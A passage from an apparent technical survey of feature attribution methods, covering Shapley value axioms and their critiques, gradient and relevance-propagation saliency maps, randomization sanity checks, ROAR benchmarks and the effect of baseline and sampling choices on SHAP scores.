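The first row matches the result of LIME's default text kernel. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, is the unweighted average of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions. It equals the Shapley value when there are two features but can differ when there are more. If the output rises from 0 to 1 only when three words are all present, the Shapley value gives each word 1/3, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

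Covert, Lundberg and Lee favour the Shapley value in their survey. They argue that it gives the most complete explanation because it divides the whole output and takes account of each feature's contribution to every coalition. They accept that the Banzhaf value may suit some uses better. Unlike the Shapley value, it always gives a feature made by merging two others the sum of their scores.

### Would people divide the credit in the same way?

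Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should agree with the one a person who understands the model would give. They tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

In one study, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's two symptoms, fever and a cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one symptom and 0 for a patient with neither. Each symptom raises the score by 5 if it is counted first and lowers it by 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value, the average of these two changes, is 1.

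In the other study, 52 people read about three men who were paid as a group according to the highest quiz score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together received 5 dollars. The top scorer adds 5 dollars if he joins the group before the runner-up and 1 dollar if he joins after, so his Shapley value is the average, 3 dollars. The runner-up's is 2 dollars and the third man's is zero.

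Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each study with the scores from SHAP and its competitors, and found that it matched SHAP's much more closely. But they didn't show how many people gave that answer, and the models had only two or three inputs. The task also favoured SHAP, because people were asked to share out credit, which is the problem Shapley set out to solve. If they had instead been asked how a cough changed the score of a patient who already had a fever, they could reasonably have answered that it lowered the score by 3.

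They also compared the methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each method, they erased the 20% of pixels whose removal, according to its scores, should do most to turn an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, the methods that approximate SHAP values more closely did better.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

The first theorem is false as Lundberg and Lee stated it. Young's result requires symmetry, and they dropped this axiom because they believed that consistency implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that it does not, with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The counterexample is a method that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by its marginal contribution. If "not" always comes first, the scores for the review are −0.1 and −0.3, which sum to −0.4. The method is also consistent, because a feature's score cannot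 fall unless its marginal contribution falls. It therefore has all three properties, but its scores are not the Shapley values.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave another counterexample and located the mistake in a step that swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. The same thesis proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry, and gives a full proof of the theorem about the kernel. Few people would object to symmetry, so the correction makes little practical difference. But the error persists: *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, still states the theorem with three properties.

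A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the value function as given. A trained model only produces outputs for complete inputs, so someone has to decide what it outputs when features are missing, and each choice leads to its own "unique" Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi found that published methods made different choices and got very different results, which in their view made the uniqueness result meaningless. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 algorithms and sorted them partly by how they remove features. SHAP's original definition accounts for correlations between known and missing features, but the most common SHAP software now ignores them, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

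Sundararajan and Najmi tried to repair the argument by applying the axioms directly to the model. In their method, Baseline Shapley, a missing feature takes its value from a baseline input. They proved that only this method satisfies linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), dummy, symmetry and two further conditions. The first is that scores must not depend on units, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature increases, then increasing that feature must not lower its score.

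However, if the last condition is replaced with another one, Integrated Gradients becomes the only method that satisfies all the conditions. The new condition requires that when a model's output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1 has an output of 216. Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients into 180 and 36. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms, so the choice between them depends on which axioms one adopts.

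The guarantee can also fail when software approximates the values. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast method for neural networks, computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them. Sundararajan and Najmi considered the product x₁x₂x₃ with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Each feature's exact Shapley value is 1/3. But if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4 each and gives x₃ 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 instead, although the function is the same.

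### Does additivity make sense for explanations?

Additivity has been the most disputed axiom. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning when the games represent predictions. They cite Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook. Without additivity, the remaining axioms also allow other divisions, such as giving zero to the features that do nothing and equal shares to the rest.

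Kumar and colleagues concede that equal shares would be useless for a linear model, where the Shapley value is sensible. With independent features, it equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. But they argue that for models that are not additive, the Shapley value is as uninformative as equal shares would be for a linear one. Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. With x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature gets 2.5, even though increasing x₂ by 1 would raise the output by 10 and increasing x₁ by 1 would raise it by only 0.5.

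Symmetry and completeness are enough to require this result, without additivity. The expected output is zero until both features are known, so their marginal contributions are identical and their scores must be equal. Anyone who rejects the scores of 2.5 has to reject symmetry, completeness or the value function.

Additivity also has a practical justification. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and Sundararajan and Najmi expect its scores to be the average of the trees' scores. They regard attribution as a forced linearization of the model, which should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) interprets additivity differently, for scores that measure how much each feature improves a model's fit to data. The scores for two pooled datasets are then the sum of the scores for each dataset.

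Young's theorem is a further reply to critics of additivity, because it derives the Shapley value without that assumption, from completeness, symmetry and a form of consistency. A critic who accepts those three conditions must also accept additivity. *Feature Importance* (2023) also questions completeness, and asks why importance should add up at all when features interact.

A linear rule can also give the same scores to very different models. For example, a model with no interaction between the words might output 0.5 for a blank review, 0.05 for "not", 0.55 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Its Shapley values are −0.45 and +0.05, the same as before, although "good" now always adds 0.05. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves a stronger result, that with three or more features one can change the value function so that the Shapley values stay the same but a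 different order of adding the features becomes the best one. Any short explanation loses some information, since here two scores replace four outputs.

### What people want explained

*Feature Importance* asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" It contrasts the Shapley value with a measure that is easier to state, the increase in a model's error when one feature is dropped. By Shapley's own description, 7.2 is the average change in output when the feature joins a random coalition. With the simpler measure, two features that contain nearly the same information can both score close to zero even when the model depends heavily on what they share, because dropping either one barely changes the error.

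An average can hide large effects. The word "good" scores only +0.05, the average of +0.4 and −0.3. Amoukou and Brunel point out that game theorists generally assume that adding a player never reduces a coalition's value, in which case contributions cannot cancel. But adding a feature can lower a prediction, so a feature that influences the output may score zero.

Kumar and colleagues also compare the scores with what people want from an explanation. Research in the social sciences suggests that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Shapley values offer a contrast between the prediction and the model's average output. But there may be no real case with that average output, so it may not be what anyone expected.

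People also select among causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the outcome among all three causes. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Shapley values therefore rank the temperature first, as people do, but still give the mutations a third of the credit.

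Defenders respond that users can choose what a prediction is compared with. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Merrick and Taly to explain why the output is f(x) and not f(r), where r comes from a set of reference cases that the user selects. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant's baseline should have the applicant's own age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only features that the applicant can change.

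Even with a well-chosen baseline, a Shapley value only compares the present input with a reference and does not measure the effect of changing that input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, while the average output is 0, so the feature's score is +2. This person might take the positive score as a reason to increase x, but 2 is already the maximum output, and any change to x would lower it.

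Kumar and colleagues also argue that developers deciding whether a model is acceptable have no standard procedure for turning the scores into a statement about the model's behaviour. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) is more critical, presenting classifiers in which a feature crucial to a prediction scores zero. It argues that even if Shapley values measure a different kind of importance, such scores would still mislead the people who rely on them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes these failures to the value functions, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes new value functions that avoid the failures. The new functions are at least as hard to compute as those in earlier studies of the complexity of SHAP scores.

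## Gradient methods and the randomization tests

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, and rerun the model on thousands of altered inputs. Neural networks allow a method that takes less computation. Developers train them with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers and calculates how fast the output changes with each number along the way. The same procedure can continue to the input, so one backward pass gives a score for each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. These maps often look convincing, and in 2018 a team mostly from Google Brain tested how much they depend on the model.

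### Gradients and saturation

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the explanation:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The function f is usually the network's score for one class, such as "bird". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe gradients as a local approximation of the features' coefficients. The gradient is therefore a linear surrogate like LIME's, but for a very small neighbourhood.

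A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this gives the feature's weight times its value, which is its whole contribution if the baseline is zero.

Both methods fail where the function flattens out, a problem researchers call saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Yet x is the only feature, and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

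Integrated Gradients avoids it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the difference between f(2) and f(0). The scores satisfy completeness for any baseline, although a different baseline gives different scores.

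The review "not good" also shows the difference. Let a and b stand for the presence of "not" and "good", with 1 for present, 0 for absent and fractions in between. The function

f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab

reproduces all four outputs of the sentiment model. At the full text, where a = b = 1, its gradient is −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". These are the effects of removing one word at a time. Integrated Gradients, starting from the blank text, gives −0.45 and +0.05, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree here because the function contains nothing more complicated than a product of two features.

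### Smoothing, filtering and coarser maps

Raw gradients of an image network tend to produce speckled maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times and averages the resulting explanations:

φ = (1/N) · Σ E(x + gₙ)

Here E is the method being smoothed and each gₙ is a new sample of normally distributed noise. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy explanations instead of their mean, and SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging. Smoothing does little to fix saturation. In the example above, each gradient is still zero unless the noise pushes x from 2 to below 1.

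Guided backpropagation gets cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through a ReLU only if the unit was active for this image. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from above to be positive. For f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with both inputs at 1, the gradient is (+1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (+1, 0). Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that the method cannot identify features that count against the output.

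Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of the pixels. This layer contains a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at different places in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, then computes

map = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

The result is a coarse map of the regions that favour the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

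### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself among the inputs. It starts with the output as the "relevance" of the last unit, and each unit then passes its relevance to the units below in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The activation of unit i is aᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the network's constant terms (biases) absorb.

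Suppose a unit receives contributions of +3 and −1 and has a relevance of 2. The basic rule passes down 3 and −1. Another rule separates positive from negative contributions and weights them by α and β, with α − β = 1 to keep the total constant. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs get 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 2 and 0, and the negative evidence disappears. All three divisions sum to 2, so the user must choose between them on other grounds.

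DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. It uses the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, where backpropagation uses the unit's slope. This solves the saturation problem. In the earlier example, moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, so x gets a score of 1.

In ReLU networks without biases, and with a reference of zero, ε-LRP and this version of DeepLIFT give the same scores as gradient times input. Propagation rules are harder to apply to transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that relevance is not conserved through layer normalization, which rescales each token's features by their own mean and variance, or through attention, whose weights depend on the input. Several newer rules treat these quantities as constants during the backward pass, so they explain the prediction given the attention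 pattern but not the pattern itself.

### Two tests with random networks

With many methods available, researchers often preferred the one whose maps looked most sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not rely on appearance. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output and moving down until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers, leaving the others intact. They ran the test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They compared the maps before and after randomization using two measures of visual similarity and the rank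 correlation of the scores, which they computed with both signed and absolute values.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because shuffling removes the relationship between image and label. They gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it cannot have described the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

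| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive scores |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fails, according to Adebayo and colleagues |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Shape of the object remains, signs change | Shape of the digit remains, signs change |

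Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM cannot help with tasks such as debugging, where the explanation has to depend on the model.

The result for Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks of the network. The visual measures and the correlation of absolute values also remained high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The scores therefore did respond to the model, since pixels that had counted for the prediction no longer did so consistently. An analyst who looks only at the picture would probably miss this, and could mistake a map from a network trained on nonsense labels for a legitimate explanation.

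### Why some maps resemble edge detectors

Multiplication by the input explains much of how Integrated Gradients performed in the randomization tests. In an image of a handwritten digit, the network receives the black background as zeros. With a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, and only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores. Even a linear model with random weights shows the effect. Its gradient looks like white noise, while Integrated Gradients produces a noisy copy of the image.

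For other maps the cause lies in the structure of the network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small one, which slides a single 3-by-3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and each a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient thus depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform region every pixel has the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

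The team therefore compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no classifier, but its output looked strikingly similar to several of the maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps and also responded least to randomization. Edges tend to outline the main object in a photograph, which is also where people expect a good classifier to look. Adebayo and colleagues warned that someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may take it as confirmation that the network recognized the bird. They also cited a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

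### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation has to depend on the model but object to the choice of images. In a picture of a single digit, a correct map could highlight only the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so its map would look like the trained network's even if the method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison.

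They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from the map of a random network. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. In the last task, they placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On all these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks clearly differed. The trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object, and plain gradients did equally well.

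These experiments show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but they cover only two methods and the weight test, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. They also don't help someone who is debugging an ordinary image classifier and cannot redesign its task. The original finding still matters to that person, because on standard images a guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld instead concluded that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be of no use for the task at hand.

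The type of network matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the weight test to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the change in the maps on six visual criteria, with a maximum of 7 points. For EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7. For Faster R-CNN, an older network, guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to filter and reduces to the plain gradient. The study used only 15 images and a subjective scoring system, so the exact scores mean little, but they suggest that a result for one combination of method and network may not apply to another.

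### Removing the top features and retraining

Randomization tests can show that a map is unrelated to the model, but not that it ranks the features correctly. Deleting the highest-scoring features would test the ranking, but as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, accuracy may fall only because the altered images are unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

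Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network after each deletion. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under study, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch on the modified images. A good ranking should remove the useful information first, so accuracy should fall steeply. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

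They then compared 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. The table gives some ImageNet results for removing 90% of the pixels, where lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| At random | 63.53% |
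| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Accuracy on the bird photographs was 66.65% with intact images, and it fell to 56.08% when pixels were removed using plain gradients but only to 65.02% with SmoothGrad. Part of the problem was that ranking by signed scores puts strong evidence against a class at the bottom. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the basic methods became slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gained much more, for reasons the team could not fully explain.

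Later work suggests that the shape of the deleted area accounts for much of the difference. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation had been deleted. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. The researchers suspected that smoothness itself helped, and when they smoothed their own method's maps, its result improved to about Grad-CAM's level.

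Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this idea in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. On bird photographs, accuracy was 61.95% after deleting a random 90% of the pixels, but 5.33% after deleting one random rectangle of the same size. Neither deletion uses any information about the model. They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods and ran ROAR again. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later benchmark designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' success probably comes from removing connected regions.

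Song and colleagues also identified a more basic problem with ROAR. It measures how useful the removed features are for predicting the label, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them. For example, an input might have two independent features, and the first alone might determine the correct label, while a badly trained model uses the second. A faithful explanation ranks the second feature as most important, but deleting it leaves the label easy to predict, so ROAR gives the explanation a poor result. An explanation that always names the first feature, regardless of the model, gets a perfect result. ROAR is therefore least trustworthy for models that rely on spurious features, where a faithful explanation would be most valuable.

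### Newer networks and newer methods

Researchers still run randomization tests on new attribution methods, with similar results. *Playing the Network Backward* applies the weight test to two convolutional networks and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After randomization, gradient maps kept hardly any of their structure, but LRP maps kept a good deal. On the vision transformer, the maps that a version of the αβ rule produced before and after randomization had a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods. However, the projections that determine where the transformer attends were not randomized, which may explain some of the similarity.

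The same study also found that the paths by which relevance travels back through the network changed drastically after randomization, even where the maps remained similar. The propagation depends on the learned weights, but much of that information is lost when the method sums all the paths that end at the same pixel. According to the paper, this dependence does not help a user who sees only the map.

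*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces another variant of LRP and reports that it nearly failed the randomization test. When the researchers randomized the last three layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network, the ranking of the pixels hardly changed, with a correlation of about 1.00, although a measure of visual similarity fell to about 0.5. Similarity measures often disagree in this way. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After full randomization, the top tenth of the patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce, yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. That score alone would suggest a clear failure, but smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are. According to *Playing the Network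 Backward*, Binder and colleagues raised a related objection in 2023, that randomizing from the top down preserves some structure from the input, which can keep similarity scores misleadingly high.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and estimating its uncertainty.

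Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models, break the activity inside a model into thousands of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers ask another language model to describe the text that activates each latent, and score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activity on further text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers instead replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

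A high score therefore does not prove that a latent reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already in the text, in which case the autoencoder could be describing the network correctly. However, they found that latents in random models typically responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small.

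*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the autoencoder instead of the language model. The researchers froze part of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders were only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones at detecting concepts in text with groups of five latents.

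## What it means to remove a feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so LIME and SHAP can only remove a feature by replacing its value with another one. The scores depend heavily on the kind of replacement.

### Fixed baselines

The simplest approach is to choose one baseline input and take every replacement from it:

v(S) = f(x_S, x̄_rest)

Here x_S denotes the input's values for the features in S, and x̄_rest denotes the baseline's values for the other features. This is the value function of Baseline Shapley.

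Common baselines are zeros, a grey or blurred image, and the average of the training data. None of them is neutral for every model. Zero makes sense for a word count, because it means the word doesn't occur, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. Averages can also be unrealistic. If half the values in a column are 0 and the other half are 10, the average is 5, which no real case has. In the version of LIME that Lundberg and Lee describe, a hidden image patch takes the average colour of the neighbouring pixels. A patch of clear sky will still look like sky, so hiding it may have little effect on the model's output.

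The choice of baseline affects what the scores mean, even when the baseline is realistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline.

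### Two ways to draw values from the data

SHAP does not rely on a single baseline. It averages the model's output over many possible values of the missing features, which it can choose in two ways. Interventional draws take the missing values from the data regardless of the features that remain:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional draws take only values that fit the remaining features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

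Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we want to remove the weight feature for someone 190 cm tall. Interventional draws take replacement weights from everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kg, while conditional draws take them only from people about 190 cm tall. If height and weight were independent, both methods would give the same results.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula. To make the calculation practical they then assumed that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. KernelSHAP takes K rows from the training data, overwrites the features in S with the values from the input, and averages the model's outputs:

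v(S) ≈ (1/K) · Σ f(x_S, xᵏ_rest)

Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP therefore estimates a different quantity from the one in its definition. It takes each set of missing values from a single row, so it preserves the correlations among the missing features but breaks their link to the features in S. Quantitative Input Influence draws each missing feature separately, so it also breaks the correlations among the missing features.

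### Inputs that cannot exist

Interventional draws can produce combinations of values that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. For the input (2, 3, 6), removing the third feature means keeping 2 and 3 and taking the third value from another row. If that value is −1, the model must make a prediction for (2, 3, −1), which is impossible in this dataset because 2 times 3 is 6. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's output depends on how it extrapolates. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives a less artificial example from census data, where interventional draws can combine the marital status "never married" with the family role "husband".

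In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often such inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, and it classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores.

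With interventional draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. This happened because the draws mixed features from cases near 0 with features from cases near 1, which created new outliers. Conditional draws produced far fewer errors, but the test was easy for them because the researchers knew the exact distribution of their artificial data and could sample from it directly.

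Reliance on unnatural inputs also lets a model's owner make its explanations look harmless.

### Credit for features the model ignores

Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs, but they can give credit to features that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data the two features are always equal, and they are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

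| Features present | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two approaches differ only in the row for x₂ alone. Interventional draws set x₁ to 0 or 1 equally often, while conditional draws always set it to 1 because x₁ has to match x₂. The interventional scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the conditional scores are 0.25 for each.

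This result doesn't contradict Shapley's dummy axiom, because x₂ changes the conditional v(S). But most users would expect a feature that the model f ignores to score zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of ten features, but conditional draws also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

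Other researchers consider such indirect influence worth knowing about. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference from a US health survey to predict death within five years. They then included body mass index, which the model did not use, in the explanation. With conditional draws, body mass index received part of the credit because it correlates with the other features. They suggest that this could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could reveal this dependence too.

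### Counting a duplicate column

Conditional scores also depend on which columns count as features. Kumar and colleagues derived formulas for a dataset in which one column is an exact copy of another. In a small example with two features, A and B, suppose that v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 2, v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 10. A adds 2 if it comes first and 10 − 6 = 4 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 3. B adds 6 if it comes first and 10 − 2 = 8 if it comes second, so its score is 7.

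Now let C be a copy of B. Anyone who knows C also knows B, so v(C) = v(BC) = 6 and v(AC) = v(ABC) = 10. Three features can be added in six orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

B's score was more than twice A's, but now all three scores are equal, although the model's predictions have not changed. The scores of B and C sum to 6.67, less than B's original 7. A gains the difference because it now comes after B or its copy in four of the six orders, where it adds more than when it comes first.

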